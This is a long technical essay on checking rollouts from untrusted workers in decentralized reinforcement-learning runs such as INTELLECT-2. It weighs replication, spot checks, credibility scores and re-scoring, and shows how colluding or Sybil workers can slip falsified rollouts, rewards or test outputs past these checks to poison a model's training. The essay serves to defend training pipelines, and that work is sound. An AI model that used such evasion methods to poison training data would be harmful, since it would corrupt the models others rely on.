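Even comparing results from two untrusted workers requires some trusted measurements beforehand, to establish how much honest machines' results can differ. If the coordinator sets the tolerance from the workers' own results, dishonest workers can widen it by returning noisy ones.

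## What duplication costs in compute and time

A quorum of two requires at least two executions of every task, the same minimum Anderson gives for BOINC projects. A network that could generate a million rollouts can therefore accept at most half a million. The loss is serious in reinforcement learning because generation already uses the most compute. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of about 4.5 units of generation compute to 1 of training, each step takes 5.5 units without duplication and 10 with it, an increase of 82%.

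The second replica adds no new training data, because honest workers with the same sampler seed return the same text. Suppose a network has enough compute for 16 generations on a problem that the model solves once in 16 attempts on average. With 16 different seeds, the chance of at least one success is 64%. With eight seeds run twice each, it is 40%. When every completion fails, GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. Duplication therefore hurts learning most on problems the model is only beginning to solve.

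Duplication takes somewhat more than twice the compute in practice, because some replicas disagree. *Volunteer Computing* (Sarmenta, 2001) gives the average as about 2/(1 − φ) executions per task when a fraction φ of results is wrong and the coordinator waits for two that match, or 2.5 executions when 20% of results are wrong. Rounding differences between honest replicas also lead to extra executions. Reproducible kernels prevent these differences but slow down every execution.

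### Waiting for the slowest worker

A quorum is complete only when its slowest member finishes. Suppose workers take between 5 and 15 minutes, with every duration equally likely. On average, one worker takes 10 minutes, but the slower of two takes 11 minutes and 40 seconds. The coordinator could send three replicas and accept the first two that match, which brings the average back to 10 minutes but uses 50% more compute than a pair.

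If each worker has a 10% chance of missing the deadline, the coordinator loses 10% of single rollouts but 19% of pairs, because both workers in a pair must finish on time. Long rollouts are the most likely to be late, so the accepted rollouts would tend to be shorter than the model's rollouts as a whole.

BOINC projects can wait for results because their tasks don't change. Einstein@Home's usual deadline was two weeks. INTELLECT-2's trainer took 22 minutes per step, so it could have updated the model more than 900 times in that period. Its servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, which cover less than two hours. If two replicas disagreed and the coordinator ordered a third after the servers had removed the weights for that task, the new worker could not download them.

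INTELLECT-2 had little time to spare even without duplication. In the run with shorter answers, the first rollouts arrived about 10 minutes after the workers received new weights, and a full batch was ready after about 22 minutes. If rollouts arrived at a steady rate, halving that rate would delay the batch to about 34 minutes. A training step took about 22 minutes, so the trainer would have to wait or use older rollouts unless more workers joined. In the run with longer answers, a batch already took 29 minutes.

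The coordinator could avoid the wait by training on the first replica immediately and using the second only to decide whether to pay. But a false rollout would then change the model before anyone noticed it.

### Replicating reliable workers less often

Most workers are honest and their machines work, so a project can save computing by checking them less often. BOINC does this with a method it calls adaptive replication. The server counts the consecutive tasks, N, for which a replica has confirmed a worker's result. Once N exceeds a threshold, the server replicates only some of that worker's tasks, and the probability of replication falls towards zero as N grows. BOINC keeps a separate count for each version of a program, because a computer's CPU may be reliable when its GPU is not.

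If the threshold is 10 and tasks above it are replicated with probability 10/N, where N is the worker's count of confirmed results, the count grows more and more slowly because it rises only when a replica confirms a result. About 140 of an honest worker's first 1,000 tasks would have a replica, and about 450 of its first 10,000. The average number of executions per task would fall from 2 to 1.14 over the first 1,000 tasks and 1.045 over the first 10,000. Anderson reports that the method brings the compute used close to that of running each task once.

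Some projects need more certainty than this. According to *Quorum of one?*, a thread on the Einstein@Home forum, the project's gravitational-wave scientists discussed adaptive replication at least twice and strongly rejected it each time. The project's search for radio pulsars ran largely on graphics cards and produced invalid results at 20 times the rate of its other searches. One volunteer blamed gamers who overclock their cards and assume that a card that runs games without crashing also calculates correctly. Rollouts are also generated on graphics cards, so a worker's good record is weaker evidence if the owner can change the card's settings at any time.

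### Spot-checking

Sarmenta proposed spot-checking as an alternative to voting that takes less compute. The coordinator occasionally gives a worker a task whose correct result it already has or will check afterwards. If the worker returns a wrong result, the coordinator discards everything that worker has submitted and may ban it. If a fraction q of all assigned tasks are checks, the total work rises by a factor of 1/(1 − q), or 1.11 when q is 10%.

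A few checks can expose a frequent cheat. If a worker falsifies a fraction s of its n results and the coordinator checks each with probability q, the probability that it checks none of the false ones is

(1 − qs)ⁿ

Suppose the coordinator checks 5% of 1,000 results from a worker that falsifies 10% of them. About five of the roughly 50 results it checks will be false, and the chance that it catches no false results is only 0.7%.

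A worker that cheats less often is harder to catch. The table uses the same 5% checking rate and 1,000 results. The last column counts a worker's false results as surviving only if the coordinator never catches the worker.

| Share falsified | False results | Chance of never being caught | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| 2% | 20 | 37% | 7.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 61% | 6.1 |
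| 0.1% | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |

The second row is close to the worst case. Sarmenta showed that, however many tasks a cheating worker does, an average of at most 1/(2.718 × q) of its false results survive. At a checking rate (q) of 5%, this is about 7.4. So few false results would save the worker almost no computing, but they may be enough to plant a phrase.

This limit holds only if the coordinator can discard a cheat's earlier results, which a trainer usually cannot do. Suppose 100 workers share INTELLECT-2's 4,096 rollouts per step equally, so each contributes about 41. A worker that falsifies 10% of its rollouts has an 81% chance of escaping detection in any one step. The coordinator catches it after about 200 rollouts on average, or five steps. By then the trainer has used most of the worker's roughly 20 false rollouts to update the model, and removing their influence would mean restoring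 an earlier version and repeating the training from there.

Spot checks also fail if workers can recognize them and behave honestly only on those tasks. With fixed sampler seeds, the coordinator can prevent this by waiting until rollouts arrive before choosing which to check.

### Credibility scores

Sarmenta combined spot-checking with voting by giving every result a credibility, the estimated probability that it is correct. The coordinator accepts a result when its credibility reaches a chosen threshold. Until then, the coordinator keeps checking the worker or sends the task to another worker.

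A worker's credibility rises with the number of checks it has passed. Suppose at most a fraction f of workers are cheats, and the coordinator bans those it catches. After a worker has passed k checks, the probability that one of its results is false is at most about

f / (2.718 × k × (1 − f))

If f is 20%, ten passed checks reduce this probability to about 0.9%, which is low enough if the coordinator can accept one false result in 100. For more certainty, the coordinator could give the same task to a second worker that has also passed ten checks. If their results match, the probability that both are wrong is about 1 in 12,000, assuming that the workers err independently and that wrong results always match.

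Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* reports simulations of 200 workers, up to 20% of them cheats. Each simulation covered ten batches of 10,000 tasks, and each published point averaged 100 simulations. With 20% cheats, reaching an error rate of one in a million required about three times the original computing when using credibility scores. By extrapolation, voting alone would have required more than 32 times as much. Another version, in which the coordinator treated every vote as a spot check of the workers involved, required slightly more than 2.5 times the original computing, even though cheats could return after being caught.

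These savings are large, but they assume that 20% of workers cheat, which is a high share. When few workers cheat, running each task on two workers already gives a low error rate, and the main advantage of credibility scores is that they can bring the number of executions per task below two. The simulated cheats also falsified results at a constant rate and independently of one another, which may not be true of real cheats.

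### Adding replicas after a disagreement

*Self-Adapting Reliability in Distributed Software Systems*, by Brun, Bang and colleagues, describes iterative redundancy, which does not require a track record for each worker. The coordinator accepts a result when it leads all other results by d votes. It starts with d replicas and accepts the result if they agree. Otherwise it sends the smallest number of new replicas that could produce the required lead. With d = 4, for example, a split of three to one leaves a lead of two, so the coordinator sends two more.

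Let r be the probability that a replica is correct. In the worst case, where all wrong replicas return the same answer, the accepted result is correct with probability

rᵈ / (rᵈ + (1 − r)ᵈ)

and each task needs about d/(2r − 1) executions.

Brun and colleagues give an example in which 70% of replicas are correct and the accepted result should be correct about 97% of the time. A fixed vote needs 19 replicas. A vote that stops when ten agree needs 14.2 on average, and iterative redundancy, which stops when one answer leads by a set number of votes, needs 9.4. They give that lead as five, but 9.4 matches a lead of four, which has the same 96.7% reliability as the vote of 19. A lead of five would need about 12 replicas and be correct 98.6% of the time.

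The gain is smaller when workers are reliable. Suppose 2% of results are wrong and wrong results always match. A coordinator that settles disagreements with a third replica uses 2.04 executions per task and accepts one wrong result in 845. If it requires a lead of two, it sends two more replicas after a disagreement, uses 2.08 executions per task and accepts one wrong result in about 2,400. The lower error rate is worth 2% more computing, but both methods still use at least twice as much computing as running each task once.

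Brun and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 10,000 workers and at least a million tasks. They also modified BOINC and ran it on 200 computers around the world, deliberately making 30% of the results wrong. Iterative redundancy was the most reliable method for every amount of computation they tested. When they made the simulated workers less reliable partway through, the additional disagreements automatically led to more replicas, so reliability hardly changed.

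The savings came with longer waits. A fixed vote sends all its replicas at once, while iterative redundancy may need several rounds, and tasks took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long in the simulations. The delay matters for rollouts because the model changes between rounds, although Brun and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter when there are always other tasks to do. A coordinator would probably do better to discard a disputed rollout than to wait for another round, unless disputes are common on a particular kind of problem.

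### When a reliable worker starts to cheat

A worker can exploit methods that rely on its record by behaving honestly until the coordinator trusts it and then cheating. In the adaptive replication example above, once a worker has completed 10,000 tasks honestly, the coordinator replicates only about 2.2% of its next tasks. If the worker then falsifies every rollout, the coordinator will accept about 44 on average before checking one. After only 1,000 honest tasks, the average would be about 13.

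The number of false rollouts a worker can get accepted before the first check keeps growing with the length of its honest record, because BOINC's replication probability approaches zero. A coordinator can cap this number by setting a minimum probability. If it always replicates at least 5% of tasks, a worker that begins to falsify everything will get, on average, at most 19 false rollouts accepted before the first check. The minimum also limits the damage from an honest worker whose graphics card begins to fail.

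Credibility scores have the same problem, because the checks a worker passed while it was honest are weak evidence of what it will do next. A worker may also escape its record by returning under a new name. Sarmenta calculated that if cheats do this after every l tasks, the error rate can be as high as about f/(ql). With 20% cheats (f) and a 5% checking rate (q), the limit is about 0.4% if each identity lasts 1,000 tasks. If each identity lasts only 20 tasks, the limit is about 20%, which is no better than having no checks.

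Iterative redundancy avoids this weakness because it ignores past behaviour. But it also can't save computing on workers that have been honest for months.

### Re-scoring instead of repeating

A trusted checker can re-score the submitted text in one pass, which avoids most of the compute and time a replica would take. INTELLECT-2 relied on this and duplicated no tasks, since its seed formula gave each worker its own prompts. Workers recorded TOPLOC fingerprints as they generated, which slowed them by about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues re-scored a random subset of the submissions, usually within a minute. Workers didn't know which submissions would be checked, so they had to record fingerprints for all of them.

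The checkers also looked at the probabilities that the model assigned to the chosen tokens. When a worker has used the required model, most of these are close to 1. If a smaller model had written the text, there would be a second cluster near 0, because the larger model would assign very low probabilities to some of the smaller model's choices. Another check tested whether the worker's files would load. If a file failed any check, the coordinator rejected it and removed the worker from the network.

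In SYNTHETIC-2, a larger run that generated samples without training on them, Prime Intellect found re-scoring to be 25 times cheaper than repeating the generation, a figure that averages the median cost for each model. Prime Intellect counts all 37 of the run's penalties as false positives, a rate of about nine per million rollouts.

In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that verification takes about 1% as much compute as generation, but their measurements suggest a higher figure. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a prompt of 512 tokens and an answer of 128, generation took 1,278 milliseconds and re-scoring took 33, or 2.6% as long. They also report an average of 0.78%, which doesn't fit these times. Their formula divides the prompt's length by the total length, which would give 80% in this test. VeriLLM has several workers re-score each result, so three workers would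 together take about 8% as long as generation.

Even these estimates may be too low for a busy network. At the throughput that Karvonen and colleagues measured for a single pass, re-scoring would take 20% to 33% as much GPU time as generation. The difference probably depends on how many requests the worker generates at once. A single request leaves most of a GPU idle, so generation takes more GPU time per rollout than it does in a full batch. A coordinator should therefore measure the ratio on its own model and hardware.

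### A budget for a million rollouts

One unit is the compute needed to generate one rollout with ordinary kernels. In the favourable case below, re-scoring takes 4% as much compute as generation, as in SYNTHETIC-2, and reproducible kernels add nothing. In the unfavourable case, re-scoring takes 25% as much, and reproducible kernels increase the compute for generation by 25%. Both cases add 1% for fingerprints when the coordinator uses re-scoring, and neither includes replicas sent to settle disagreements.

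| Method | Rollouts checked | Total cost, favourable case | Total cost, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Full pairs | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 5% replication | 50,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,312,500 |
| Full re-scoring | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,260,000 |
| 10% re-scoring | 100,000 | 1,014,000 | 1,035,000 |

Full re-scoring adds the same overhead as 5% replication in the favourable case and less in the unfavourable case, and it checks 20 times as many rollouts. Replication's overhead is high in the unfavourable case because every worker must use the slower kernels, even if the coordinator never replicates its rollouts.

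Partial checks usually catch a cheating worker but can let most of its false rollouts into the training data. In the earlier example, a worker contributes 1,000 rollouts and falsifies 100. If each check always recognizes a false rollout, 10% re-scoring has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all 100, compared with 0.7% for 5% replication. But if the coordinator can't discard earlier results and doesn't ban the worker, about 90 of the 100 still reach the trainer with 10% re-scoring, and about 95 with 5% replication. Either full pairs or full re-scoring would stop all 100.

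The table also does not show who does the work. Untrusted workers can run replicas, but re-scoring needs trusted hardware. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training, training on a million rollouts takes about 222,000 units. Full re-scoring adds 40,000 units (18%) to this in the favourable case and 250,000, more than the training itself, in the unfavourable case. A coordinator with little hardware of its own might then have to re-score only a sample.

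The trainer may already perform a similar pass. INTELLECT-2's trainer ran every rollout through the model to calculate token probabilities, because those from the workers' software weren't accurate enough. But it used newer weights than the workers had, so its results couldn't be compared directly with the workers' fingerprints. A coordinator that ran this pass with the workers' version of the weights could calculate the probabilities and check the fingerprints together.

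### What re-scoring leaves unchecked

Re-scoring tests the text the model generated, but a rollout can also contain text from other sources. Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite and the worker replaces the real output, "3 tests failed", with "all tests passed". The worker then runs the model correctly from the false message, and the model declares the task complete. If the checker treats the message as part of the prompt, every generated token passes. An honest replica would run the tests and get a different output, which would expose the change.

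The same is true of the environment's state. A worker could start an agent in a copy of a program where the bug is already fixed, or give it a database that contains the answer. The tokens would still follow from what the agent read, but a replica that starts from the coordinator's copy would normally read something else.

Rewards also need to be checked. In INTELLECT-2, workers ran the programs that the model had written and reported the rewards. The published checks required only that rewards fall within set limits, so a worker could report success for a program that failed its tests. The limits also had to allow for a penalty of 0.0003 for every token by which an answer missed its target length. An answer that overshot by 20,000 tokens would correctly lose 6 points, compared with the 1 point earned for solving the task.

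The coordinator can recalculate the reward for single answers like these without a replica. This takes almost no compute or time for a mathematical answer. Running a program takes longer, but only 26,000 of INTELLECT-2's 285,000 tasks involved programming.

To check an agent's rollout, the coordinator can repeat the recorded actions in a new copy of the environment and compare the outputs. This needs no language model, because the actions are already in the rollout. If an agent spends ten minutes generating text and five minutes running tests, the repeat takes about five minutes and may not need a GPU. A coordinator without enough machines could have a second worker repeat the actions and still re-score the generated text on its own machines. Like a replica, this repeat can't check a rollout that depended on a live website.

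## How colluding workers defeat a quorum

A quorum can fail even when every machine works properly, because workers can agree in advance on a wrong result. The formula e²s gives the chance that two replicas are both wrong and still match, but it assumes that workers make errors independently. Colluding workers return the same false result on the same tasks, so their errors are not independent and s is 1.

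*Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) gives formulas for how often a quorum accepts wrong results when saboteurs act independently and when they collude. Suppose 3.5% of workers are saboteurs, each tries to cheat on about 3.35% of its tasks, and a majority of three replicas decides. If the saboteurs act independently, the coordinator accepts about 4 wrong results per million tasks, even if wrong results always match. If they coordinate and cheat only when they hold a majority of a task's replicas, it accepts about 240 per million.

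### Lies, copies and shared bugs

Two matching replicas can mislead the coordinator in three ways.

| Why the replicas match | Effect on the learner | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|
| The workers agreed on a lie | It trains on whatever the colluders chose | The liars earn payment, and an honest worker they outvote earns nothing |
| One worker copied the other's correct result | It gets a genuine rollout, but no independent check of it | The payer pays twice for one generation |
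| Honest workers share a bug | It may see the same error in many rollouts | Workers with the bug earn payment, and workers without it may lose theirs |

In *A Dynamic Approach for Characterizing Collusion in Desktop Grids*, Canon, Jeannot and Weissman count shared bugs and viruses as collusion because both make several workers return the same wrong result. But honest workers don't try to hide their errors, so a shared bug usually causes visible disputes with workers that don't have it.

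A volunteer on the MilkyWay@home forum recalled in *Questionable Cruncher Discussion Thread* that some people had built a faster version of the program that kept fewer digits. Its bad results matched one another, and correct results failed validation.

Language models that judge rollouts can make the same errors too. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing networks of AI agents, warns that the correlation between judges' verdicts may approach 1 when they all run on the same model, in which case three judges would be little better than one.

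### How often colluders control a task

Suppose a share c of a large pool of workers colludes and the coordinator assigns replicas at random. The coordinator accepts a result if the first two replicas match, and otherwise assigns a third to decide.

If the colluders always return the same lie, they win outright when they hold both of the first two replicas, which has probability c². They hold exactly one with probability 2c(1 − c), and then win if the third replica also goes to a colluder. The share of tasks on which the coordinator accepts a lie is

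c² + 2c(1 − c) × c = 3c² − 2c³

At c = 0.2, this is 10.4%. But the first two replicas disagree on 32% of tasks, and the colluders lose four in five of these disputes, so the coordinator soon has plenty of evidence against them.

More careful colluders lie only when both of the first two replicas are theirs, and do the work honestly otherwise. The coordinator then accepts lies on c² of tasks, or 4% at c = 0.2, and no disputes arise. In an INTELLECT-2 batch of 4,096 rollouts, that would be about 164 false rollouts per step. Because these colluders have perfect records, a coordinator using adaptive replication would soon stop replicating most of their tasks, and they could then lie without a partner.

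Running three replicas every time makes this kind of collusion visible. If colluders lie whenever they hold at least two of the three, they again win 10.4% of tasks, but on 9.6% of tasks an honest worker returns a different result. On the remaining 0.8%, the colluders hold all three replicas and there is no disagreement. For this reason, Silaghi and colleagues argue that a project needs at least three replicas of each task to identify colluders.

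In a small pool, c² overstates the risk because the same worker cannot receive both replicas of a task. With 10 workers and 2 colluders, the first replica goes to a colluder with probability 2/10, and the second then goes to the other colluder with probability 1/9. The colluders therefore control 1 task in 45, or 2.2%, while c² is 4%. With 200 colluders among 1,000 workers, they control 3.98% of tasks, almost the same as c².

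Colluders need only a small share of the workers to control a few tasks in a large run. Szajda, Lawson and Owen show in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations* that if each of N tasks goes to two workers, colluders who make up a fraction c of the workers can expect to hold both replicas of about c²N tasks. Doubling their share therefore quadruples the number of tasks they can expect to control. They can expect to control at least one task if c is at least 1/√N, which is 1.6% of the workers for a batch of 4,096 rollouts and 0.1% for a million rollouts.

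### What a larger quorum buys

The coordinator can require more matching results. The table shows the share of tasks on which it would accept a lie. The first column is also the minimum number of executions per task.

| Matching results required | 20% collude and lie only when all the initial replicas are theirs | 20% always lie | 60% always lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 68.3% |
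| 4 | 0.16% | 3.3% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 73.3% |

Requiring three matches instead of two takes at least 50% more computing and removes four-fifths of the undisputed lies. But if most workers always lie, a larger quorum makes the result worse, because a larger sample is more likely to reflect the dishonest majority. The last column also applies to honest mistakes. If 60% of workers install a software update with a bug that affects every rollout, a quorum of two will accept the wrong text about 65% of the time.

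*AgentCity* models a panel of three judges in the same way. With one colluder, the panel still detects at least 55% of bad results, but with two it detects none. A panel of five can tolerate two colluders at 1.67 times the cost.

The size of the colluding group matters more than how often it lies. Canon, Jeannot and Weissman simulated 2,000 workers in *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, using records of when real SETI@home machines were available. The coordinator sent each task to four workers and accepted a result when three of them matched. When 40% of the workers always lied together, up to about 30% of the accepted results were wrong.

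A group of 10% of workers that always lies and a group of 40% that lies a quarter of the time both falsify 10% of all results. But when three matching results are required, the smaller group gets a false result accepted on 0.9% of tasks by the voting formula, and the larger group on 7.9%. The larger group also did much more damage in the simulations.

The coordinator can get more protection from a few extra replicas by hiding how many each task has. In one scheme from Szajda and colleagues, about 78% of tasks have two replicas, 18% have three and the rest have more. Colluders who hold two replicas of a task can't tell whether an honest worker holds another. The chance that one does is about 50%, because colluders are more likely to get two replicas of a task that has more of them. That chance falls to about 43% if the colluders hold a fifth of all replicas. The scheme uses an average of 2.26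 executions per task, 13% more than giving every task two replicas. The coordinator has to wait for every replica before it accepts a result, or it could accept a false one before the extra replicas come back.

### Many accounts with one owner

BOINC can refuse to send two replicas of a task to the same user, but it recognizes users by their accounts. One person can register many accounts, known as Sybil identities, and receive both replicas. *An Alternate Multiplicity-2 Task Assignment Scheme for Distributed Computations*, by Szajda, Owen and colleagues, uses SETI@home, which gained more than 5,000 new user names on some days, as an example of how easily accounts multiply.

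Suppose a network has 100 honest workers. Someone who adds 25 accounts, each as active as an honest worker, controls 20% of the pool and receives both replicas of 3.9% of tasks. Adding 100 accounts instead raises these shares to 50% and 25%.

Accounts that always lie need almost no computing power, because they can invent their results. Accounts that lie only when paired with another colluder need more, because they have to generate honest rollouts for all their other tasks. At c = 0.2, those are 80% of their tasks, so inventing the rest saves at most 20% of their computing. Copying saves only 10%, because one account in each colluding pair still has to generate the rollout. But if workers can abandon tasks without a penalty, colluders can drop every task they don't share with each other and do no honest work.

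Numerical classes give Sybil identities another advantage. In the earlier example of 100 workers, only 4 had an L40S graphics card. If an attacker adds 10 workers and the coordinator pairs everyone at random, the attacker holds both replicas of about 0.75% of tasks. If the attacker rents 10 L40S machines instead and the coordinator pairs workers only within classes, the attacker has 10 of the 14 workers in that class and holds both replicas of about half of its tasks. If all workers are equally fast, that is 6.3% of the network's tasks, more than eight times as many.

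### How colluders find shared tasks

Colluders need to know when they hold replicas of the same task, and they can find out by sharing a list of the tasks they receive and looking for duplicates. Replicas can't be disguised, because an exact match between their outputs requires the same prompt, weights and sampler seed.

*SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024) assumes that colluders exchange messages and lie only when they form a majority on a task. It also assumes that colluders remember old tasks and answer honestly when they see one again, because they think the coordinator is testing them.

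Colluding workers may share more tasks if they can choose when to request work. BOINC machines can, and Anderson describes how the server fills their requests from a cache of about 1,000 replicas. Suppose the cache holds both replicas of 500 tasks, and two colluding accounts each take 50 replicas at random, one immediately after the other. They will share 2.6 tasks on average. If the coordinator instead chose the partners at random from 10,000 workers, the average would be 0.005.

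A user whose computers request work at the same moment may also receive both replicas of a task, despite the rule against it. In *I'm My Own Grandpa ... umm ... Wingman!*, Pope, an Einstein@Home volunteer, reported that two of his computers had received both replicas of a task, and another volunteer noticed that the server had sent them in the same second. A third volunteer suggested that the server had checked the second request before recording the first. The project's staff confirmed that the rule was on and called the failure a serious error. The failure affected 729 of about 900,000 tasks. The staff soon found the cause but withheld the details until they had a fix, to avoid attracting cheats.

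The rule can also be missing. Haselgrove (2012) reported in *New work, but a configuration problem* that LHC@home had sent both replicas of each of three tasks to the same computer, probably because a line was missing from the project's settings.

### Random assignment, delays and commitments

The coordinator can stop workers from timing their requests by keeping a pool of waiting workers and choosing among them at random, which makes it harder for a worker to get the same task as someone it can copy. VeriLLM (Wang et al.) makes the random choice publicly checkable. The party that assigns the work publishes a random number with a proof that it came from the agreed calculation, and anyone can check that the assignments follow from that number. But random assignment doesn't reduce the colluders' share below c², and they can still compare tasks afterwards.

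Delaying the second replica until the first worker has finished makes it harder for workers to coordinate a lie. The scheduling method of Canon and colleagues assigns a task to only one worker at a time. A colluder that receives the task first must decide whether to lie before it knows whether a partner will receive it too, because waiting to find out would make it miss its deadline.

Suppose the colluders decide to risk it. A colluder that receives the first replica always lies, and any colluder that receives a later replica repeats the lie. If a third replica settles disagreements, the share of tasks on which the coordinator accepts a lie is

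c × [c + (1 − c) × c] = c²(2 − c)

At c = 0.2, this is 7.2%, more than the 4% they could get without the delay. But they now cause disputes on 16% of tasks and lose disputes on 12.8% of tasks. The delay therefore forces them to either work honestly or risk being caught. It also roughly doubles the time per task, and Szajda and colleagues point out that it doesn't eliminate collusion.

Delay is less useful against copying. The first worker can't copy, because nobody else has generated the rollout yet, but it can save its honest result and pass it to a partner that receives the second replica. Canon and colleagues' argument that delays and deadlines make stored results useless to colluders holds only for false results.

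Where workers can see one another's submissions, a commit-then-reveal procedure prevents copying from strangers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfiCoEvalChain*, use one in a network whose members score language models on benchmarks. It relies on a hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from a piece of data but that doesn't reveal the data:

1. Each worker chooses a secret random number and publishes hash(result, random number).
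2. After the deadline for hashes, each worker publishes its result and random number.
3. The network recalculates each hash and rejects any result that doesn't match.

Each worker first publishes a hash of its result combined with a random number, and reveals both only after every worker has published a hash. This way, no worker can see another's result while it can still change its own. Without the random number, a copier could work out an easily guessed result from its hash. For example, if the result were only a reward of 0 or 1, the copier could calculate both hashes and see which one matched. The hash should also include the worker's identity. Otherwise a copier could publish another worker's hash as its own, wait for that worker to reveal its result and random number, and then repeat both. The coordinator should treat a failure to reveal as a wrong result, or a liar could stay silent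 when it sees that its partner has answered honestly.

None of this stops workers who agreed on a false result beforehand. Each worker hashes that result with a different random number and reveals it at the proper time, and the results match. Yang and colleagues assume that workers don't communicate, so their model doesn't cover this attack.

VeriLLM has the same limitation. Its checkers publish a commitment to the model's internal values, and the system then picks at random which values they must show. Colluding checkers who invent consistent values before committing can still show whichever ones it picks. Wang and colleagues therefore add a check that compares the values with the published tokens. They also let a single checker overturn the group's verdict with a cryptographic proof that the calculation was wrong, but this requires at least one checker to be honest.

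### Collusion on rollouts

Comparing texts can't reveal copying when workers share a sampler seed. If workers made their own random draws, two identical long rollouts would be strong evidence of copying. With a shared seed, honest workers should return identical text, so colluders can generate a rollout once and submit it twice. The learner still gets a good rollout, but nobody has independently checked it, even though the payer paid for that check.

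Colluders who hold both replicas can also ignore the assigned seed, generate many correct completions, and submit the longest one for both replicas, which brings back the padding attack. A trusted checker that re-scores the submission with the assigned seed would probably expose them.

Even so, a quorum limits how much colluders can poison. Blagoev and colleagues assume that dishonest participants cooperate and that their effect depends on their share of the completions, so one dishonest participant in four is equivalent to two in eight. Colluders who make up 25% of the workers supply 25% of the completions without a quorum, but control only 6.25% with a quorum of two if they avoid disputes.

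How the coordinator divides the work affects what colluders can do with the completions they control. Suppose 20% of workers collude and each step has 256 prompts, as in INTELLECT-2, with a GRPO group of 16 completions for each prompt. If the coordinator assigns whole groups, the colluders hold both replicas of about 10 groups per step. They can fill each one with the half-and-half mix of poison and gibberish that has the most influence. If the coordinator assigns every completion separately, they control the same 4% of completions, but only 0.64 per group on average. The chance that they control at least half of a particular group is then about 1 in 16 million.

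Szajda and colleagues found the same effect when they divided ordinary tasks into pieces. With four tasks, eight workers and two colluders, assigning each task to one pair of workers gives the colluders control of a whole task one time in seven. Splitting the work into 28 pieces, one for each possible pair, always gives them control of one piece, which is the same amount of work on average. Dividing groups of rollouts means that workers no longer run identical batches, so the coordinator needs software whose results don't depend on the batch.

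Comparing success rates instead of texts lets colluders cheat without sharing any tasks. Suppose 20 of 100 workers each discard enough failures to raise their success rate by one percentage point. If each submits 4,096 completions, together they add about 820 successes, but each will usually stay below the 2.2-point detection threshold.

Colluders can also shift the average that the coordinator compares workers against. If a share c of workers each add d points to their success rates, the average rises by cd, so each colluder exceeds it by only (1 − c)d. If half the workers collude and add 4 points, they appear 2 points too high and the honest workers appear 2 points too low.

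The median is harder to move. Yang and colleagues use it to compare benchmark scores, and a coordinator could do the same with success rates. If 20% of workers collude and report extremely high rates, the median rises only to the 62.5th percentile of the honest workers' rates. But if more than half collude, they can set the median.

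## Detecting and deterring collusion

A coordinator that can't keep colluders apart can look for them in past votes, make cheating unprofitable, or settle disputes in a way that lets one honest worker defeat any number of liars.

### Counting votes against each worker

Colluders can win the vote on a single task, but voting records over many tasks can reveal them. Silaghi and colleagues send every task to three workers and wait until each worker has completed about 30 tasks before making any decisions. When two workers outvote a third, the outvoted worker gets two votes against it and the other two get one each. Suppose 10% of workers lie independently on half their tasks. Over 30 tasks, such a worker collects about 30 votes against it, compared with about 3 for an honest worker, so workers who lie independently are easy to find.

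Colluders are harder to find than independent cheats because they rarely lose a vote. Once the coordinator has set the independent cheats aside, it looks for tasks on which two workers outvoted one who seems honest. It sends two more replicas of each such task to the workers with the cleanest records. If the new results overturn the vote, the original winners are probably colluders. The coordinator then repeats any task that three of the suspected colluders handled together.

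Silaghi and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers and 10,000 tasks, with 100 runs for each mix of honest workers, independent cheats and colluders. The error rate was at least ten times lower than with a simple vote of three, and the extra checks added less than one replica per task on average. In the hardest case, 40% of workers colluded but used only 5% of their opportunities to lie, and about one accepted result in 1,000 was still wrong.

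The simulated colluders lied when they held two of the three replicas. If they lied only when they held all three, nobody would vote against them, and this method would never find them. With 40% colluders, they would hold all three replicas on 6.4% of tasks. Silaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solution to this. They consider such behaviour unlikely and expect the error rate to stay around one in 1,000, but that would be true only if the colluders chose not to lie on nearly all of those tasks.

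### Grouping workers that vote alike

Staab and Engel, in *Collusion Detection for Grid Computing*, compare workers in pairs. Each time two workers receive the same task, the coordinator notes whether they ended up on the same side of the vote. If this happened c times, and they were on opposite sides d times, their estimated rate of agreement is

(c + 1) / (c + d + 2)

A clustering program then groups workers that usually agree. The coordinator treats the largest group as honest and all other workers as suspects.

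Staab and Engel simulated 100 workers, 10 of them colluders, with three replicas per task. A colluder that always lies almost never agrees with an honest worker, so an average of four shared tasks per pair was enough to identify every colluder. Colluders that lie only when they hold a majority disagree with an honest worker on the same task only when the third worker is also a colluder, which happens about one time in eleven. Finding nearly all of them took about 60 shared tasks per pair. A second clustering program found none of them, even with 200 shared tasks per pair.

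Collecting sixty shared tasks for every pair of workers takes many batches. A network of 100 workers has 4,950 pairs, and a task with three replicas covers three of them, so the coordinator needs 99,000 tasks, or about 24 batches of the size INTELLECT-2 used. With 1,000 workers, it needs about 10 million tasks, or more than 2,400 batches, and colluders could change accounts long before it collects them.

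If colluders outnumber honest workers, the method gives the wrong answer. The colluders form the largest group, and the coordinator treats the honest workers as suspects.

### Estimating collusion while the work continues

Canon and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by treating workers that behave alike as one group. Every worker starts in its own group. The coordinator merges two groups after they have shared enough tasks without a disagreement, and splits a group when two of its members disagree. It updates its estimates after every result instead of waiting for a large batch.

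The coordinator can then estimate how often two groups lie together by comparing them with the largest group, which it assumes to be honest. Let a be the rate at which the two groups agree with each other, and h and k the rates at which they agree with the honest group. The probability that they lie together is at most

(1 + a − h − k) / 2

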